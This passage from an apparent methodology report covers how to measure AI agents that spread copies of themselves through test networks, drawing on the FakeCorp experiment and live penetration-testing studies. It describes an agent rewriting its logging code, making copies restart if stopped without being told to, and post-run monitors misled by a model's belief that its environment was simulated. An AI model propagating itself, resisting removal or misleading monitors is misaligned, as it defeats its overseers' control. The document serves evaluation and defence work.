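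Ready-made attack tools seem to have mattered less in FakeCorp. The agent succeeded on published software flaws about as often without a standard attack toolkit as with one. An evaluator who removed only the attack toolkit and found little change might wrongly conclude that supplied tools in general don't matter.

*Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery* recommends that researchers report the success rate along with the harness, environment, task and budget, rather than simply saying that a model can self-replicate, because a weak harness can hide an ability that a stronger one would reveal. For supplied tools, this means listing which stages of the spread the tools handled and, if possible, giving the success rate at each stage with and without the tools.

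### Proof that a copy is running

The FakeCorp agent's logs can't prove that it spread, because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code. Each copy used part of that code to send its plans, commands and results to a central database, so changing the code, even for an unrelated reason, could stop the reports or make them false.

Guan and colleagues added two checks that didn't rely on these records. After each run, a script used an account the researchers had created beforehand to log in to every host. It looked for running copies and other traces, including local records of copies that had started but later stopped. A second program tested from outside whether the agent's remote access to the host still worked and whether it had administrative rights. The central records supplied the times of events.

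Counting a copy only when the records and the checks agree prevents false claims from counting as spread, but it can miss real copies. If each method independently missed 5% of copies, together they would confirm only about 90%. An average count of 20.4 would then mean that about 22.6 hosts actually had a copy. An evaluator can publish the number of disagreements to show how large this error might be.

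The checks also need protection from the agent. An account that lets a script into every host could let the agent in too, much as the leaked administrator passwords did. The evaluator could avoid needing such an account by inspecting a saved image of each host's disk from the physical server, but a disk image alone can't show that a copy is still running. Even a running copy may not be a working replica, so the evaluator can check whether it goes on to scan or attack other hosts.

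Guan and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the agent had identified the right weakness and to classify why attempts failed. This was necessary because the agent described weaknesses in its own words, but it makes FakeCorp's 82% identification rate and its figures on why attempts failed less certain than the number of hosts with a copy. Classifying a sample by hand would show how often the judging model is wrong.

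A judging model can also be misled by the agent's account of events. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to look for reckless behaviour or sabotage. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor for self-propagation could make the same mistake if it relied on the agent's statements about which hosts it had reached.

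Evaluators also need to check independently after a run that no copies remain. In two FakeCorp runs, the agent set a host to restart its copy automatically if anyone stopped it, although it had not been instructed to do so. The researchers removed these settings when they found them. Restoring every host from a clean image is safer than stopping each copy by hand.

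## Checking the network against reality and reporting the result

Checks on each host can confirm where an agent left working copies of itself, but not whether it would do as well on a network in real use. Evaluators can gather evidence about its likely performance there in four ways.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a known worm | Whether connections and timing behave as they did in a recorded outbreak | Whether an agent would find the hosts as hard as real ones |
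| Give human testers the same network | Whether the planted weaknesses work, and whether there are other ways in | How far an agent would spread |
| Run the same agent on a live network | Whether the agent finds and exploits weaknesses as well there | Whether it would copy itself, because nobody can safely let it try |
| Change one feature at a time | How much that feature alters spread in the test network | Which setting matches a real network |

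### Replaying a known worm

An evaluator can replay an old outbreak by writing a harmless program that picks its targets as the original worm did, releasing it in the test network and comparing its growth with the worm's recorded growth. Researchers tried this about twenty years ago on DETER, a shared testbed for security experiments. *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed* reports that preliminary experiments showed a testbed could reproduce a worm's spread through company networks in more detail than simulation alone.

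Size is the main difficulty. The Code Red worm infected about 360,000 computers, while testbeds of that period rarely had more than a few hundred machines. In *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics*, Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues (2004) studied the effects of shrinking the network, using the Slammer worm as their benchmark. Attacks per copy fell as Slammer spread, and their models apparently reproduced this only when vulnerable hosts were in uneven clusters, joined to the rest of the internet by connections of different speeds. A small network can therefore preserve this behaviour, but probably not if all its hosts and connections are alike.

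Shrinking the network also distorted the results by making the worm spread earlier and the outcome vary more from run to run. The worm probably spread earlier because it needed fewer doublings. Starting from one host, a worm needs 17 or 18 doublings to reach half of 360,000 hosts, but only about four to reach half of 36. At Code Red's early growth rate, that takes about seven hours in the large network and two in the small one. Results probably varied more because chance matters more in a small network. If each host independently has a 62% chance of ending up with a copy, the standard deviation is about 14% of the average with 33 hosts and 1.4% with 3,300.

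The test reproduces the worm's growth rate only if the evaluator shrinks the address space by the same factor as the number of vulnerable servers. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a server that Code Red could infect, so a test with 36 such servers needs about 430,000 addresses, nearly all of them empty. Without the empty addresses, the worm would find targets thousands of times faster than it did in 2001. The evaluator can then run a second test with 40% as many vulnerable servers. Growth should slow in proportion, as Staniford and colleagues inferred when Code Red restarted in August 2001.

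In a network as varied as FakeCorp, an evaluator would first have to add a group of hosts that share an old flaw. A close match would still be weak evidence of how an agent would spread. A worm like Code Red infects nearly every vulnerable host it reaches, and its speed depends mostly on the network. An agent often fails, and it spends most of its time waiting for its language model. A mismatch is more informative because it points to a fault in the test network, such as a wrong firewall rule.

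### Human testers

Human testers can check that the planted weaknesses work. They may also find other ways in, which would mean a host is weaker than the evaluator thought. They can also point out what makes the network look artificial, such as empty folders or accounts nobody has ever used.

One tester isn't enough to find a network's weaknesses, at least where nobody knows them all beforehand. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search a university's live network, and scored up to ten hours of each person's work. Together the ten found 49 valid weaknesses, but the average person found about seven. Most participants found the same two, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. An evaluator who lets hosts age naturally and hires a single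 tester to count the weak ones could therefore miss most of them.

People and agents also struggle with different hosts. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote console. ARTEMIS, the agent that Lin and colleagues built, works from the command line and found that route only after they gave it hints. Modern browsers would not load another server's management page, so the professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. Human testers can therefore confirm that a host is exploitable, but their failure to exploit one doesn't show that it is safe from an agent.

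### One agent in two settings

The university network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets (ranges of addresses). Most ran Unix-like systems, and the university scanned for weaknesses every month. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directed an average of about three sub-agents at a time. The scoring rewarded severe weaknesses and technically difficult attacks.

The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were valid. Ranked only by the number of valid findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each. A version that used only GPT-5 beat five of the ten. Lin and colleagues consider their samples too small for statistical tests, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

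The study is more useful here as evidence that artificial tests can miss large differences between agents. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of separate hacking puzzles, when it ran in ARTEMIS, and 45.9% in an older harness called CyAgent. On the live network, it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The gap was probably smaller on Cybench because the puzzles don't require an agent to manage a long search across many hosts.

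Incalmo did worse still, despite its success in emulated networks. It stalled during the early scans and found nothing on the live network. This is the closest published case of the same system being tested in both settings, but the comparison isn't clean. The live attempt also used GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, and the live network had 8,000 hosts, while the emulated ones had at most 50. Any of these differences could have caused the failure. Claude Code and another system, MAPTA, also found nothing, but they refused the task, so their results don't show how capable they are.

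ARTEMIS succeeded without propagating itself. No participant had to install a working copy on a captured host, and all of ARTEMIS's sub-agents served a single attacker. Participants could earn points by confirming a weakness without exploiting it. ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on, whereas the best professionals more often used what they found to get further into the network. The rules banned destructive actions, and every participant started with a student's account. IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show how long a copy would survive.

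The 49 weaknesses, about one for every 160 hosts, give a rough idea of how much rarer weaknesses are in a managed network than in FakeCorp. The real rate is probably higher, because ten hours is a short search, but some weaknesses wouldn't give an attacker control. If 0.6% of hosts were exploitable, each copy of the FakeCorp agent would have to make about 420 attempts before removal for R to reach 1.

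Lin and colleagues propose building emulated copies of live networks that researchers can run repeatedly. An evaluator could then make a proper comparison by running the same agent, with the same model and instructions, on both the copy and the live network. For a self-spreading agent, the evaluator would have to remove the replication stage and get the owner's consent for the live run. If the agent took control of two hosts a day in the copy and one every two days on the live network, spread in the copy would probably be about four times too fast. This assumes that starting a replica is equally hard in both.

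### The cost of changing one feature

An evaluator can find out how much a simplification matters by running the test with and without it. The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, *d*, and on the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each condition needs about this many runs:

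n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

Detecting a difference of three hosts takes 18 runs per condition (n = 17.8), using FakeCorp's ±3.2 hosts as the standard deviation. At seven days each, that is 126 run-days per condition and 252 for the two conditions together.

| Difference in hosts with a copy | Runs per condition | Run-days for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 574 |
| 3 | 18 | 252 |
| 5 | 7 | 98 |
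| 7 | 4 | 56 |

A standard correction for estimating σ from so few runs adds about one run per condition.

Guan and colleagues don't define the ±3.2, but it is presumably a standard deviation, since the ±1.1 they give for the number of generations (5.1 ± 1.1) is probably one. If 1.1 were the standard error of the average, the standard deviation would be about 4.3, which is impossible because every run reached between one and seven generations. If 1.1 were a 95% confidence interval, as in their growth chart, the standard deviation would be about 2. Only two runs reached seven generations, so a standard deviation that large would require three or four others to have stopped after one or two. If the 3.2 is a confidence interval, detecting a difference of three hosts would take nearly 60 runs per condition.

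Because networks can run in parallel, the calendar time is shorter than the total run-days. Guan and colleagues ran 15 networks at once on 30 processors, and the same equipment could complete 36 runs in three weeks. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, running the language model for all 36 would cost about $24,000.

Some features also change how much results vary between runs. By the earlier estimate, dividing FakeCorp into three segments would cut the average by about seven hosts. According to the table, four runs per condition would be enough for a difference that large, but results vary more between runs in a segmented network, so about ten would be needed.

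### Cheaper designs

Shortening the runs saves less than it seems to, because the evaluator needs more of them. In FakeCorp, a feature that reduced spread by three hosts after seven days would probably reduce it by only about 1.5 after three days. If the variance between runs shrinks in proportion to the number of copies, the evaluator would need 37 three-day runs per condition, or 111 run-days, compared with 126 for seven-day runs. Short runs also miss late events, such as a gateway being compromised on day five.

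An evaluator can test several features in fewer runs by combining them. Suppose the features are segmentation, extra background activity and fully patched hosts. Testing each against a shared baseline takes four conditions of 18 runs, or 72 runs. Running each of the eight possible combinations five times takes only 40. Each feature is present in 20 of those runs and absent from the other 20, so every run helps to measure every feature. At seven days per run, the total falls from 504 run-days to 280.

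This design gives each feature's average effect, which can mislead if the features interact, as leftover passwords and segmentation probably do. An evaluator would need about 144 runs to detect that the presence of one feature changes another's effect by three hosts.

Many features affect individual attacks, so the evaluator can measure their effects per attempt rather than per outbreak. Detecting a drop from 44% to 30% in the share of attempts that gain control takes about 183 attempts per condition. FakeCorp produced about 66 attempts per run, so each condition would need three runs, or about 21 run-days. In practice more attempts are needed, because attempts on the same host tend to succeed or fail together. Using the same hosts in both conditions reduces that problem. This method works for testing changes to hosts or tools, but testing changes to the layout or defenders still requires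 full runs.

### The likely direction of each error

The next table grades the evidence for the direction of the error each simplification causes. The size of the error is usually much less certain. "Strong" means that the direction follows from how spread works, or that someone changed only that feature and measured the result. "Moderate" means that the evidence comes from a related setting or very few runs, and "weak" means that it is mostly calculation or expert judgement.

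| Simplification | Likely effect on measured spread | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness on every host | Inflates | Strong: an agent can't take a host that offers no way in |
| Hints about targets or weaknesses | Inflates | Strong for gaining control: Liu and colleagues tested the same agents with and without hints |
| A short time limit | Deflates | Strong: repeated attempts added about seven hosts in FakeCorp |
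| A flat network | Inflates | Moderate: layered layouts stopped some agents, but nobody has changed only the layout |
| No defenders | Inflates | Moderate: AI defenders slowed or stopped an attacker, mostly in single runs |
| A conspicuous attacker in a defended network | Deflates | Moderate: Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their tests overestimate detection |
| Automatic blocking without simulated users | Deflates | Moderate: Nyberg and colleagues measured it with a conventional attack tool |
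| No distracting files or services | Inflates | Moderate: logs show agents wasting many actions on them |
| No leftover passwords or open sessions | Deflates | Moderate: the Equifax breach and one accidental FakeCorp run |
| Ready-made replication tools | Inflates, unless a real attacker would have them | Moderate: agents without them often failed at this stage in Palisade's tests |
| Far fewer hosts than the real network | Earlier spread and more variable results | Moderate: Weaver and colleagues found both in models of Slammer |
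| One planned route into each host | Deflates | Weak: calculation only |
| A shared pool of processors | Inflates early spread | Weak: estimates of capacity |
| No live internet | Unclear | Weak: missing downloads hinder the agent, but a prepared collection helps it |
| An agent that recognises the test | Unclear | Weak: Anthropic's replays didn't involve self-propagation |

Instructions may not be enough to make a conspicuous attacker quieter. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it didn't behave that way. An evaluator who compares "careful" and ordinary instructions therefore has to check the logs to confirm that the careful agent was quieter, because otherwise the two conditions may be the same test.

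### A reporting sheet, applied to FakeCorp

A published result is easier to judge if the report covers the items in the first column of the table below. The other columns apply these items to the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the fullest test so far of an agent that spreads through a network.

| Item | Reported for FakeCorp | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Capability test, not a forecast for well-defended networks | — |
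| Hosts and exploitable share | All 33 hosts, with their planted weaknesses; 100% exploitable | Any unplanned ways in |
| Layout and logins | Flat; some hosts share passwords | A map of which logins work where |
| Everyday activity and defenders | Ordinary logs; no defenders | How much everyday activity there was |
| Model and harness | A downloadable model from 2025; an outline of the harness | The model's name and the step limits |
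| Supplied help | Replication tools, vulnerability reports, some logins, shared processors | Success rate without the replication tools |
| Instructions | The overall objective | The wording, and whether the model ever refused |
| Time | Seven days per run | Average time per attempt |
| Runs | 15 on one network design; one other excluded, with the reason | The meaning of "±" |
| Success at each stage | Finding, control and replication, with attempts for each host | Which attempts the percentages leave out |
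| Proof of copies | Logs and separate checks of each host | How often they disagreed |
| Growth | A curve and a family tree for every run | New replicas per replica in a fixed period |
| Comparison with reality | None of the four checks | At least one of them |

On 26 of the 33 hosts, the published success rate is higher than the successes divided by the attempts. One host, for example, has 14 successes in 17 attempts but a published rate of 87.5%, which matches 14 out of 16. The percentages seem to leave out some attempts, and anyone using them in a forecast needs to know why. Leaving out an attempt is reasonable if it failed because the test platform broke down, but it inflates the success rate if the agent gave up.

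Guan and colleagues withheld details of the harness to make the worm harder to rebuild, and they plan to give vetted researchers access. That is a good reason not to publish the step limits or the prompt wording. But explaining what "±" means and reporting the time per attempt and the number of disagreements between logs and checks would help readers without helping an attacker.

Air and colleagues, by contrast, published their code, prompts and experiment records. They also give confidence intervals and the number of refusals for each model. However, the campaign included more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt, while the two main results tables cover 618 runs and combine different versions. A rate for each version would show whether the wording affected the results.

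With the sheet filled in, an evaluator can state the FakeCorp result so that it is hard to misread. The test used one flat, undefended network of 33 exploitable hosts and gave the agent ready-made replication tools and a shared pool of processors. In 15 seven-day runs, the agent placed confirmed copies on an average of 20.4 hosts, with a standard deviation of probably 3.2.
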